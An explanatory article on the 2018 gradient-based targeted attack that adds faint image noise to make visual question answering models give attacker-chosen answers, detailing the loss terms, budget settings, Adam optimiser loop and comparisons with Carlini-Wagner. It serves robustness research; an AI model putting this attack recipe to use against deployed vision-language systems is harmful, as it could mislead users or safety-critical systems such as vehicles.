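# Gradient-based image noise attacks on visual question answering models, from the 2018 attack to its successors

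## How visual question answering models work and what an adversarial image is

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Given a photograph of a road junction and the question "What color is the traffic light?", a VQA model should answer "green" if the light is green. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err. In *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) altered such a photograph with noise too faint for a human observer to notice, and the model's answer changed from "green" to "red". The same group revised the work as *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2018). Their method, called the 2018 attack here, computes the noise from the model's gradients, which are the rates at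 which its answer scores change as each pixel value changes.

### Question answering as classification

Most VQA models from 2015 to 2018 picked their answers from a fixed list rather than writing them, because a list of common answers covered most of the data. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, collected three questions for each of 204,721 photographs and had ten people answer every question. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave exactly that answer. People could type any brief phrase, but 89.32% of the answers were a single word, and about 38% of the questions drew a "yes" or a "no". The thousand most frequent answers covered 82.67% of all the answers in the training and validation data. A model that chooses from a fixed list therefore loses little, and it can use the methods of image classification, where a network sorts pictures into a fixed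 set of classes.

Agrawal and colleagues built a model with the standard design. A convolutional network passes small learned filters over the image in many layers and turns it into 4,096 numbers. A recurrent network reads the question one word at a time, carrying a running state from word to word, and turns it into another string of numbers. The usual type of recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory). The model converts both strings to a length of 1,024, multiplies them entry by entry, and passes the product through a small classifier that scores every answer on the list. This model reached 57.75% accuracy. A version with no access to the image still reached 50.39%, because many answers can be guessed from the question alone, such as the color of a banana, which is mostly yellow.

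The length of the answer list is a design choice. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2016), Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz compared lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 answers on models that took only the question as input, and 2,000 worked best. A longer list covers more questions but adds answers with few training examples. By 2017 the leading models typically used the 3,000 most frequent answers. These models cannot give an answer outside the list, whether or not the image has been altered. Not every model chose from a list. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes an early model that used a second LSTM to produce the answer one word at a time.

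The last layer of the classifier gives each answer a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. The cross-entropy loss for a stated answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Suppose the list held only three answers to the traffic light question:

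| Answer | Logit | Probability | Cross-entropy loss, if this is the stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | 4 | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| red | 2 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
| yellow | 1 | 0.042 | 3.17 |

The model answers "green" because that entry has the highest probability. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all three wouldn't change the probabilities. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the stated answer approaches 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over 3,000 answers would have a loss of about 8.0 on each of them.

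Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss of the correct answer, whereas the 2018 attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to lower the loss of an answer the attacker chose. If the noise swapped the logits of "green" and "red", the loss for "red" would fall from 2.17 to 0.17 and the model would answer "red".

### The two models first attacked

Xu and colleagues chose two models with similar accuracy but very different internal designs. The first was MCB, which Fukui, Park and colleagues introduced in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (2016). An ensemble of seven MCB models won the 2016 VQA challenge with 66.5% on the standard test set, against 64.8% for the runner-up.

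MCB takes its image features from ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network already trained to classify photographs, and its question features from a two-layer LSTM. It combines the two in a new way. Entry-by-entry multiplication pairs each image number with only one question number. An outer product multiplies every image number by every question number, but with 2,048 numbers on each side and 3,000 answers, it would need 12.5 billion weights. MCB approximates the outer product by adding each entry, with a random sign, to a random position in a new vector, once for the image and once for the question. Convolving the two new vectors gives the same result as compressing the full outer product, with far less computation. A final layer computes the 3,000 logits from the resulting vector of 16,000 numbers.

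MCB also uses attention. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 holds a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. The model combines each of these with the question and computes a score for the region, and a softmax over the regions turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention map. The model then replaces the grid by a single weighted sum:

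$$v = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the feature vector of region $i$ and $a_i$ its weight. For the traffic light question, a good map puts most of the weight on the lamp and little on the sky. In the tests of Fukui and colleagues, attention raised the accuracy of MCB from 59.83% to 62.50%.

The model computes such a map from the same pixels that the attacker can change, so the map may not protect it. Noise in the sky would carry almost no weight if the map stayed the same, but noise may shift the weight to another part of the picture. It may also alter the features of the lamp.

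The second model was N2NMN, short for End-to-End Module Networks, which Xu and colleagues abbreviate to NMN. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. While MCB runs every question through one fixed network, N2NMN assembles a new network for each question from small reusable parts called modules. For example, a recurrent network called the layout policy converts the question "how many other things are there of the same size as the matte ball?" into the expression *count(relocate(find()))*. The *find* module produces an attention map over the matte ball, *relocate* turns that into a map over the other objects of the same size, and *count* turns the second map into scores for the possible answers. Other modules intersect two maps, compare the objects under them, or describe what one map picks out. Each module that needs words from the question receives a weighted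 mix of them, so *find* receives mostly "matte ball" and *relocate* mostly "size".

The layout policy takes only the question as input, so changing the image cannot alter which modules run or in what order. An attacker who controls only the pixels has to change the maps and features that pass between modules to affect the answer. That still leaves the attacker considerable room, since attention maps are nearly all that these modules exchange.

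The modular design improves accuracy on questions with long chains of reasoning. On CLEVR, a dataset of rendered geometric objects, Hu and colleagues reached 83.7%, while the best attention model without modules in their comparison reached 68.5%. On ordinary photographs the advantage nearly disappears, with N2NMN at 64.9% and MCB at 64.7% using the same ResNet-152 features. This makes the two models useful for studying attacks, because they differ mainly in what happens after the image encoder. The match is imperfect because the pretrained MCB model that Xu and colleagues downloaded was also trained on a second dataset, Visual Genome.

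### Adversarial images, attackers and distances

Adversarial images are older than VQA models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the small change that would most increase the network's error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth alone cannot be the cause.

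For a VQA model the attacker's target consists of a question and an answer together. Write $f(I, Q)$ for the model's answer to question $Q$ about image $I$. The attacker starts from an original image $I^{ori}$ and looks for an image $I^{adv}$ such that

$$f(I^{adv}, Q) = A \quad \text{while} \quad d(I^{adv}, I^{ori}) \le B$$

Here $A$ is the answer the attacker wants, $d$ measures the distance between the two images, and $B$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. The perturbation is the difference between the two images. The attacker does not change the question.

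An attack that seeks one particular wrong answer, as here, is targeted, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes both versions of the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. The untargeted version moves each pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the loss of the correct answer, and the targeted version in the direction that lowers the loss of the chosen answer.

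Xu and colleagues studied only targeted attacks, for two reasons. First, an untargeted attack can succeed without doing harm, because the new answer may mean nearly the same as the old one. In VQA, "white", "tan" and "off-white" can all be right answers to one question. Second, a real attacker usually wants a specific answer, such as a "yes" to "Is there a stop sign in front of the car?", which would make a self-driving car brake. Success rates from targeted and untargeted studies are not directly comparable, because producing one chosen answer out of 3,000 is harder than producing any wrong answer.

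Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and often computes the image on an accessible model instead, hoping it will also work on the hidden one. The 2018 attack is white-box, and Xu and colleagues also assumed that the model had no defence. They acknowledged that real attackers may have fewer advantages, but argued that defences should be designed against a strong attacker.

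An 8-bit image stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and an attack has to clip its results to that range. The 2018 attack measures the distance between the original and altered images by the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared change over all $N$ values.

$$\mathrm{RMSE}(x, x') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k - x'_k)^2}$$

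Most later attacks use the l-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The fast gradient sign method suits this measure because it shifts all the pixels at once, as Carlini and Wagner explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

The two measures can differ widely. If every value changes by 20, both distances are 20. If one value in a hundred changes by 200 and the rest stay the same, the RMSE distance is still 20 but the l-infinity distance is 200. The first version of the 2018 attack had an RMSE budget of 20, about 8% of the full range. On an image of 448 by 448 pixels, the size MCB takes, that budget could turn a black square of 35 by 35 pixels completely white. Such a change would be obvious, so an RMSE budget alone cannot guarantee that a perturbation is invisible. Xu and colleagues relied on sample images to show that their perturbations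 were hard to see. An l-infinity budget of 20 would rule out the white square, and any image within it also lies within an RMSE of 20, so the l-infinity limit is stricter at the same number. In papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, the same 20 becomes 0.078.

### What researchers knew in 2017

By 2017 it was well established that image classifiers were easy to fool. Researchers still disagreed about systems that must first locate something in the picture, especially object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label each box. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing adversarial objects did not disrupt detection from a moving vehicle. They suspected that each pattern worked only from a narrow range of distances.

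In October the same group tested two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on altered stop signs that had fooled a classifier. The group reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that both detectors found these signs about as well as ordinary ones. Their explanation was that the classifier had received neat crops of the sign, whereas a detector places its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

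In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made the object detector Faster R-CNN miss or mislabel stop signs and faces, and the same images fooled YOLO, another detector. A tiny change was enough for a single image, but a pattern that worked across distances and angles had to be large and conspicuous. They thought the single-image result had no practical significance. That is fair for a roadside sign but less so for a VQA model that accepts image files, because the attacker can set the exact pixel values and doesn't have to account for viewing angle.

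The work on VQA changed its emphasis during this debate. The first version, of September 2017, covers only question answering, with MCB and N2NMN as the two targets. Its title alludes to the habit of calling VQA a "visual Turing test", and Xu and colleagues were interested in whether the language side of a model might help it resist noise in the image. The version of April 2018 has a new title and adds an attack on a dense captioning model, which marks out regions of an image and writes a caption for each. The paper appeared that June in the proceedings of the computer vision conference CVPR, and it presents the vulnerability of "more complex vision systems" as an open question. The December result had already partly answered that question for detectors. The dense captioning attack also justifies the word "localization" in the new title, since MCB and N2NMN weight regions of an image but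 draw no boxes.

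## The loss function: pushing the model towards a chosen answer

The attacker wants an image within the perturbation budget on which the model gives a chosen answer. An optimiser cannot search for this directly because the model's answer is the highest-scoring entry on the list, which stays the same under small changes to the pixels and then jumps. Between jumps, the gradient is zero. The attacker instead needs a number that varies smoothly with the pixels and falls as the model comes closer to the chosen answer.

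Xu and colleagues built this number from three terms. Write $t$ for the target answer and $r$ for the rival, meaning the answer the model currently gives. $L_t$ and $L_r$ are the cross-entropy losses of these two answers on the current image $x$. The attack minimises

$$\xi(x) = L_t + \lambda_1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[r \ne t] \cdot (\tau - L_r) + \lambda_2 \cdot \max\big(0,\; d(x, I^{ori}) - B + \epsilon\big)$$

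The factor $\mathbf{1}[r \ne t]$ equals 1 while the model gives any answer other than the target, and 0 once it gives the target.

### The three terms

The target term, $L_t$, stays active throughout the attack, and lowering it raises the target's probability.

Minimising the rival term, $\tau - L_r$, raises $L_r$ and so lowers the probability of the rival $r$, the answer the model currently gives. The rival can change during the attack. If the model starts with "green", the attacker wants "red", and after some steps the model predicts "yellow", the term then acts on "yellow". The supplement to the 2018 paper at one point describes $r$ as the prediction on the original image, but the algorithm recomputes it at every step. Otherwise, the attack would keep lowering the probability of "green" after the model had stopped predicting it.

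The distance penalty is zero until the image is more than $B - \epsilon$ from the original, then rises in proportion to the excess. Xu and colleagues used the RMSE as the distance $d$, taking it from an earlier study of image classifiers, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). That study abbreviates it to RMSD.

| Setting | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 20, as RMSE on the 0 to 255 scale | largest distance allowed |
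| $\epsilon$ | 2 | how far inside the budget the penalty starts |
| $\lambda_1$ | 1 | weight of the rival term |
| $\lambda_2$ | 10 | weight of the distance penalty |
| $\tau$ | $\log K$, about 8.01 for 3,000 answers | constant that keeps the rival term from going negative |

With these values, the penalty starts at a distance of 18. The constant $\tau$ does not affect the gradient, so it never changes the direction the pixels move. It matters only for the two theorems discussed below.

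### Why the first two terms amount to a difference of logits

The softmax formula gives the cross-entropy loss of any answer $i$ as

$$L_i = -\log p_i = -z_i + S, \qquad S = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The quantity $S$ is the same for every answer. While the model still gives a wrong answer, and with $\lambda_1 = 1$, the target term and the rival term therefore add up to

$$L_t + \tau - L_r = (-z_t + S) + \tau - (-z_r + S) = z_r - z_t + \tau$$

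$S$ cancels, leaving the rival's logit minus the target's, plus a constant. With any $\lambda_1$ other than 1, the sum would also contain $(1 - \lambda_1)S$ and so depend on all 3,000 logits.

Apart from the constant, this is the loss that Carlini and Wagner had recommended for image classifiers in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wrote it as

$$f(x) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

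While the model's answer is not the target, the rival has the highest logit, so the inner expression is $z_r - z_t$. The loss stops falling once the target's logit leads all others by $\kappa$.

The pixel gradient of plain cross-entropy, $L_t$, is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. The target's weight is $-(1 - p_t)$, and every other answer's weight is its own probability. Suppose the target has probability 0.05 and a rival has 0.60. Minimizing $L_t$ pushes the target's logit up with weight 0.95, the rival's down with weight 0.60, and the other 2,998 logits down with a combined weight of 0.35. Adding the rival term changes these weights to exactly 1, 1 and 0, so only the target's and rival's logits affect the gradient.

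An untargeted attack that maximises plain cross-entropy can choose an image the model still classifies correctly over one it gets wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with many classes. On one image, the probability is spread almost evenly, with the correct class very slightly ahead. On the other, two classes share nearly all the probability, and the correct one is just behind. With 3,000 classes, the loss is about 8.0 on the first image and 0.69 on the second, so the attacker picks the first.

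Cross-entropy can also misrank perturbations in targeted attacks. Suppose one perturbation gives the target answer a probability of 0.30 and no other answer more than 0.01, while another gives the target 0.45 but a rival 0.50. The target's cross-entropy is 1.20 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so minimising it favours the second perturbation, which fails. The difference of logits is negative in the first case and positive in the second, so minimising it favours the first perturbation, which succeeds.

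How much this helps in practice is less clear. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses on 1,000 random instances and reported the results for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With randomly chosen targets, both cross-entropy and the difference of logits succeeded every time, but cross-entropy needed about a quarter more noise. Its mean Euclidean distance, which is the RMSE multiplied by the square root of the number of pixel values, was 4.35, against 3.47 for the difference of logits. They call cross-entropy the worst performer, although three losses built directly on probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of the instances.

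Carlini and Wagner explain the gap by the difficulty of balancing distance against loss. Their attack minimises both together, with a constant weight $c$ on the loss. If the loss has a tiny gradient near the original image and a large one near the goal, no single weight suits the whole path. They report gradients of about $2^{-20}$ at the start and $2^{-1}$ at the end for their cross-entropy candidate. Those figures are hard to reconcile with cross-entropy in its usual form, whose gradient with respect to the target's logit has a magnitude close to 1 while the target is improbable. Even if the explanation is correct, it has little bearing on the 2018 attack, which does not weigh distance against loss until the image reaches a distance of 18.

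Later comparisons usually favour the difference of logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked image classifiers trained to resist attack. They ran the attack for 100 steps with each loss and measured how much accuracy the classifier kept. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Carlini-Wagner loss, which uses the difference of logits, was stronger than cross-entropy on 12 of 15 models under an l-infinity budget. It usually lowered accuracy by a further 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. On one model the difference was 39 points, because cross-entropy had left accuracy at 79%, which made a weak defence look strong. Cross-entropy was slightly better on all five MNIST models.

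Recomputing the rival at every step also has some indirect support. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied Square Attack, a black-box method that alters random square patches of an image. On the classifier ResNet-50, it succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and on 98.7% with a margin loss that looks up the strongest wrong class each time. The cross-entropy version reached 98.0% when, after a short initial phase, it switched to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class was leading. These attacks were untargeted, so they used the lookup to choose the class to move towards, whereas the 2018 attack is given its target answer and uses the lookup to choose which answer to push down. The result shows that knowing the strongest rival helps, but it is weak evidence about how often a targeted attack has to check.

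### What differs from the Carlini-Wagner attack

The equality with the Carlini-Wagner loss holds only until the target becomes the most probable answer. With $\kappa = 0$, the Carlini-Wagner loss is then zero and has no gradient, so the attack minimises only the distance to the original image. This draws the image back towards the original until the target is barely more probable than the runner-up. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a further slight change can undo such a result. A positive $\kappa$ guards against this. With $\kappa = 2$, the loss keeps falling until the target is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the runner-up.

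In the 2018 attack, the rival term switches off once the target becomes the top answer, but the target term stays active. The attack therefore keeps raising the target's probability, with no fixed margin at which it stops, until the stopping rule ends the run.

However, the push weakens as the target becomes more probable. The weight on the target's logit is $1 - p_t$, so it falls to 0.30 when the target's probability reaches 0.70 and to 0.01 when it reaches 0.99. Rounding errors can also distort such small gradients. Yu and colleagues analysed four cases where this can happen to the gradient of cross-entropy, including successful targeted attacks. To correct for it, they rescale the logits at each step according to the gap between the two largest.

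Researchers who need a target to score far above the alternatives have often replaced cross-entropy for this reason. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists several replacements used in targeted attacks that are meant to work on other models as well. One is a loss based on the logit, and another approach divides the logits by a temperature so that the probabilities saturate later. The shrinking gradient matters less for the 2018 attack, since the image only has to fool the model that supplied the gradients.

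The second difference is how the attacks treat distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works by minimizing the distance plus $c$ times the loss, with a suitable $c$ found by binary search. The 2018 attack treats all images within a distance of 18 alike, so a perturbation of 17 is as good as one of 5 if the answer probabilities are the same. This suits an attacker who has decided how much noise an observer will overlook and gains nothing from using less, but it is a poor way to measure the least noise needed. Xu and colleagues report an average distance below 10, about half the limit, although no term in the objective favors smaller distances.

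Beyond a distance of 18, the penalty adds 10 to the objective for each further unit. While the target answer is still behind, an extra unit of distance lowers the objective only if it cuts the rival's lead by more than 10 logits, which means shifting the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000.

A simpler way to enforce a budget is to clip the image back inside it after every step. Carlini and Wagner warn that clipping can work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because it changes the image without updating the stored momentum. The 2018 attack used Adam, which is one of these optimisers. A penalty avoids the problem because it acts through the gradient.

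Xu and colleagues compared their objective with a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the two differences above make the comparison hard to interpret. Their version of the attack had no margin $\kappa$, so it stopped raising the target answer's score once that answer ranked first. An attack that stops there will leave the target with a lower probability than one that continues. A positive $\kappa$ would probably have reduced that difference. Their version also used a single weight of 0.1 on the distance, which they chose by grid search, whereas the original attack searches for its weight by bisection.

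### A worked example

Partway through an attack on a model with 3,000 possible answers, the target might have a probability of 0.05 and the model's current answer, the rival, 0.60, with the image at a distance of 12 from the original. The target term is then $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.00. The rival's cross-entropy is $-\log 0.60$, or about 0.51, so the rival term is $\log 3000 - 0.51 \approx 8.01 - 0.51 = 7.50$. The distance is below 18, so there is no penalty.

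Some steps later, the target's probability has reached 0.70 and the distance has grown to 19. The target term is now $-\log 0.70$, about 0.36, and the rival term is zero. The penalty is $10 \times (19 - 20 + 2) = 10$.

| Term | Target 0.05, rival 0.60, distance 12 | Target 0.70, distance 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Target term | 3.00 | 0.36 |
| Rival term | 7.50 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0 | 10 |
| Total | about 10.5 | about 10.4 |

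The totals are almost equal, but the attack failed in the first case and succeeded within the budget of 20 in the second. The objective alone is therefore a poor measure of success once the penalty is active.

For the first image, the gradient acts on the logits of the target and the rival, which differ by $\log(0.60/0.05)$, or 2.48. For the second, raising the target's probability could lower the loss by at most 0.36, while moving the image one unit closer to the original would lower it by 10. If the image returned to a distance of 18 with the target still at 0.70, the total loss would fall to 0.36.

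### What the two theorems guarantee

Xu and colleagues proved two statements about the objective. The first is that the rival term is never negative when $\tau = \log K$, where $K$ is the number of answers. The probabilities of the $K$ answers add up to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$. The model's current answer has the largest probability, so its cross-entropy is at most $\log K$, and subtracting it from $\tau$ cannot give less than zero. For 3,000 answers, this bound is 8.01, which is the cross-entropy when all answers are equally likely.

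When $\lambda_1 = 1$, this choice of $\tau$ also separates the objectives of successful and failed attacks. If the target is winning, the same argument shows that the target term is at most $\log K$. If it is losing, the first two terms add up to $\log K$ plus the rival's lead. Leaving ties aside, an image within a distance of 18 therefore has an objective below $\log K$, or about 8.01, if it fools the model as intended and above that if it doesn't. Of the two perturbations compared earlier, the one that succeeds (target at 0.30) has an objective of 1.20, and the one that fails (target at 0.45) has an objective of about 8.11.

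The second theorem concerns the budget. If

$$\lambda_2 \epsilon > L_t(I^{ori}) + \lambda_1 \tau$$

then every image that minimises the objective lies within the budget $B$. Here $L_t(I^{ori})$ is the cross-entropy of the target on the unaltered image.

The proof compares the original image with any image outside the budget. An image at a distance greater than $B$ has a penalty greater than $\lambda_2 \epsilon$. Its rival term is nonnegative by the first theorem, and cross-entropy is never negative, so its total loss also exceeds $\lambda_2 \epsilon$. The original image has a distance of zero, so it has no penalty, and its rival term is at most $\lambda_1 \tau$. Its total loss is therefore at most $L_t(I^{ori}) + \lambda_1 \tau$. Under the stated condition, the original image has a lower loss than any image outside the budget, so no such image can minimize the loss.

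The penalty works because the margin $\epsilon$ starts it 2 units below the limit $B$, so it has already risen to 20 when an image reaches the limit. If the penalty started exactly at $B$, it would be almost zero for an image slightly over the limit, and a small gain in the target's probability could outweigh it.

With the published settings, the condition becomes $20 > L_t(I^{ori}) + 8.01$. It holds if the target's cross-entropy on the original image is below about 12, which means the model gives the target a probability of more than about 1 in 162,000. This threshold is about 54 times lower than the 1 in 3,000 that each answer would get if probability were spread evenly over the list. Most answers that suit the question should meet the condition easily, but an answer of the wrong kind, such as a color in reply to "How many?", might not. In that case the theorem doesn't guarantee that the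 attack will stay within the budget, although it may. Doubling $\lambda_2$ to 20 would raise the limit on the cross-entropy from 12 to 32.

The guarantee applies only to the true minimum of the objective, which no gradient method is certain to find for a deep network. The algorithm also checks only the model's answer, not the distance, before it returns an image. Xu and colleagues report that the finished images usually had no penalty and that the distance never exceeded 18 by more than 2. The evidence that the images respected the budget is therefore this observation, and the theorem only gives a reason to expect it. Even at the true minimum, the attack fails if no image within the budget produces the target answer, because the minimum still lies within the budget.

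### Two errors in published descriptions

Anyone who reimplements the comparison attack from the supplement will run into a misprint. Xu and colleagues print the Carlini-Wagner loss there as

$$\max(0,\; L_r - L_t) + \lambda\, d(x, I^{ori})$$

The model's current answer has the highest probability and therefore the lowest cross-entropy, so $L_r - L_t$ is never positive. The first part of the loss is then always zero, and minimising the rest would return the original image. In the worked example, $L_r - L_t$ is $0.51 - 3.00 = -2.49$, so the maximum is 0. The correct order is $L_t - L_r$. This equals $z_r - z_t$ and matches the original definition by Carlini and Wagner, who subtract the target's logit from the highest of the other logits.

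The printed formula is still wrong if $r$ is read as the prediction on the original image. The first part would then be zero until the target scored higher than that answer, after which it would push the target back down. The mistake is almost certainly only in the text, because the comparison attack reached the chosen answer in most of the reported trials, which it could not have done with this loss.

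The other error is in *VQAttack* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which describes the 2018 attack as adding noise under an l-infinity limit, whereas its budget is an RMSE of 20. The confusion may come from the attack's random starting noise, since Xu and colleagues draw each value of it from between $-B$ and $B$. After that first step, the only limit on the change to a single pixel value is the range of valid values.

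Yin and colleagues limit their image noise by l-infinity distance, and their description makes the 2018 attack seem to use the same kind of limit. An l-infinity limit is stricter than an RMSE limit of the same size, so the 2018 attack's success rate under its RMSE limit is not evidence that it would do as well under an l-infinity limit.

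## The optimiser: how Adam turns gradients into image noise

The gradient measures how steeply the objective rises or falls as each pixel value changes. The optimiser is the rule that converts this slope into a change of a specific size in the pixel value. Xu and colleagues used Adam, while most later attacks on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text, use simpler rules that keep only the sign of the gradient.

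### The attack loop

For each image, question and target answer, Xu and colleagues run this loop:

1. Add random noise to the original image, drawing the change to each value evenly from the range −20 to 20.
2. Run the model on the current image and the question, and read off its answer.
3. If the answer is the target and the loop has made at least 50 updates, return the image.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel value.
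5. Update the image with Adam at a learning rate of 1.0 and go back to step 2. After 1,000 updates, return the image whether or not it works.

The attack repeats the optimisation loop from different random starts and keeps the best result. Carlini and Wagner had recommended this as a precaution against poor local optima.

Noise drawn uniformly from −20 to 20 has an RMSE of $20/\sqrt{3}$, or about 11.5, so the starting image is within the budget of 20 and below the distance of 18 at which the penalty begins. The reported average distance for the finished images is less than 10, which is hard to explain. With no penalty at this distance, Adam's changes should normally increase the distance beyond the initial 11.5. Clipping would explain only part of the gap, since it affects only values close to black or white. The code may have used less starting noise than the printed algorithm.

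A random start contains no information about the image or the target. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a network to supply better starts for attacks on vision-language models. With these starts, existing gradient attacks succeeded more often and needed fewer steps. In the 2018 attack, the random start is used mainly to make the repeated runs differ.

The stopping rule affects how much probability the fooled model assigns to the target answer. If the target becomes the most probable answer after 10 updates, the loop runs 40 more, which usually raise its probability further. If this first happens after 400 updates, the loop stops immediately, and the target may be barely ahead. The loop returns the current image even if an earlier one was better.

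### How Adam sets the size of a step

Plain gradient descent, usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves each pixel value by the learning rate times its gradient. An image for MCB has 448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 values, so each value's gradient tends to be tiny. For example, if every value differs from the original by the same amount and the distance is just over 18, the distance penalty's gradient is 10/602,112 per value, or about 0.000017. At a learning rate of 1.0, SGD would need about 60,000 steps to move the image back by one grey level.

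Adam instead divides by the recent size of the gradient. For each pixel value it keeps two running averages, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this and then takes the step:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+s}$$

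Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $s = 10^{-8}$.

On the first step, $m_1$ is $0.1g$ and the correction turns it back into $g$. In the same way, $\hat v_1$ is $g^2$. The step is then

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g| + s}$$

With a learning rate of 1.0 and a gradient of 0.0001, this comes to 0.9999, or almost exactly one grey level. SGD would move the same value by 0.0001. Adam's first step moves every pixel value up or down by about one grey level, unless its gradient is zero or close to $10^{-8}$. Adam's first update also preserves the signs of the gradient, which *MineGrad* (2026) exploits to recover training text from the updates of a language model.

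RMSProp, the third optimiser that Xu and colleagues tried, also divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, but it divides the current gradient instead of the average $m_t$. Its basic form doesn't correct for the running average starting at zero. The table compares the rules at a learning rate of 1.0, with a decay rate of 0.9 for RMSProp. The last column shows a rule that uses only the sign of the gradient, with a step of one grey level.

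| Situation of one pixel value | SGD | RMSProp | Adam | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, gradient 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First step, gradient 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Many steps later, gradient steady at 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Many steps later, gradient switching between 0.0001 and −0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The last row shows the effect of the average $m_t$. When the gradient keeps changing sign, the pixel is probably close to a good value. The positive and negative gradients then nearly cancel in Adam's average, so its steps become small, while RMSProp and the sign rule keep moving the pixel back and forth by a full grey level.

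Adam also slows down when the gradient shrinks, which happens once the target answer becomes probable. Suppose a pixel's gradient is steady for 20 steps and then drops to a hundredth of its size. By step 50, Adam moves the pixel by less than a tenth of a grey level per step, because $v_t$ still reflects the earlier, larger gradients.

Early on, however, the steps are large relative to the budget. If every value kept moving in one direction, unrelated to the starting noise, the image would go from a distance of 11.5 to 18 in about 14 steps. The penalty would then take effect well before the minimum of 50 updates. Adam rescales the combined gradient of the penalty and the answer terms, so the penalty can reverse a pixel's movement even though its own gradient is tiny.

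Xu and colleagues report that Adam always gave the best success rate of the three optimisers. They give no figures for this comparison, and the only learning rate they mention is 1.0. If they used that rate for SGD as well, SGD was unlikely to succeed. A higher rate would have helped, but no single rate suits all pixels. At a rate of 10,000, a pixel value with a gradient of 0.0001 moves by one grey level, while one with a gradient of 0.01 moves by 100. Their finding is good evidence that Adam works without much tuning, but only weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned alternative.

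### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 255

A pixel value of 250 may receive starting noise of +15 and become 265, which an 8-bit image cannot store. Adam's updates can also push values out of range, and the printed algorithm has no step that prevents this. Saving such an image would cut the value to 255, changing the noise after the last check of the model's answer. The code probably clipped the values at some point, but anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose where.

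For their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, Xu and colleagues do give a method. They write each pixel value as

$$x = 255 \cdot \frac{\tanh(w) + 1}{2}$$

and let the optimiser change $w$. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, $x$ stays between 0 and 255 for any $w$.

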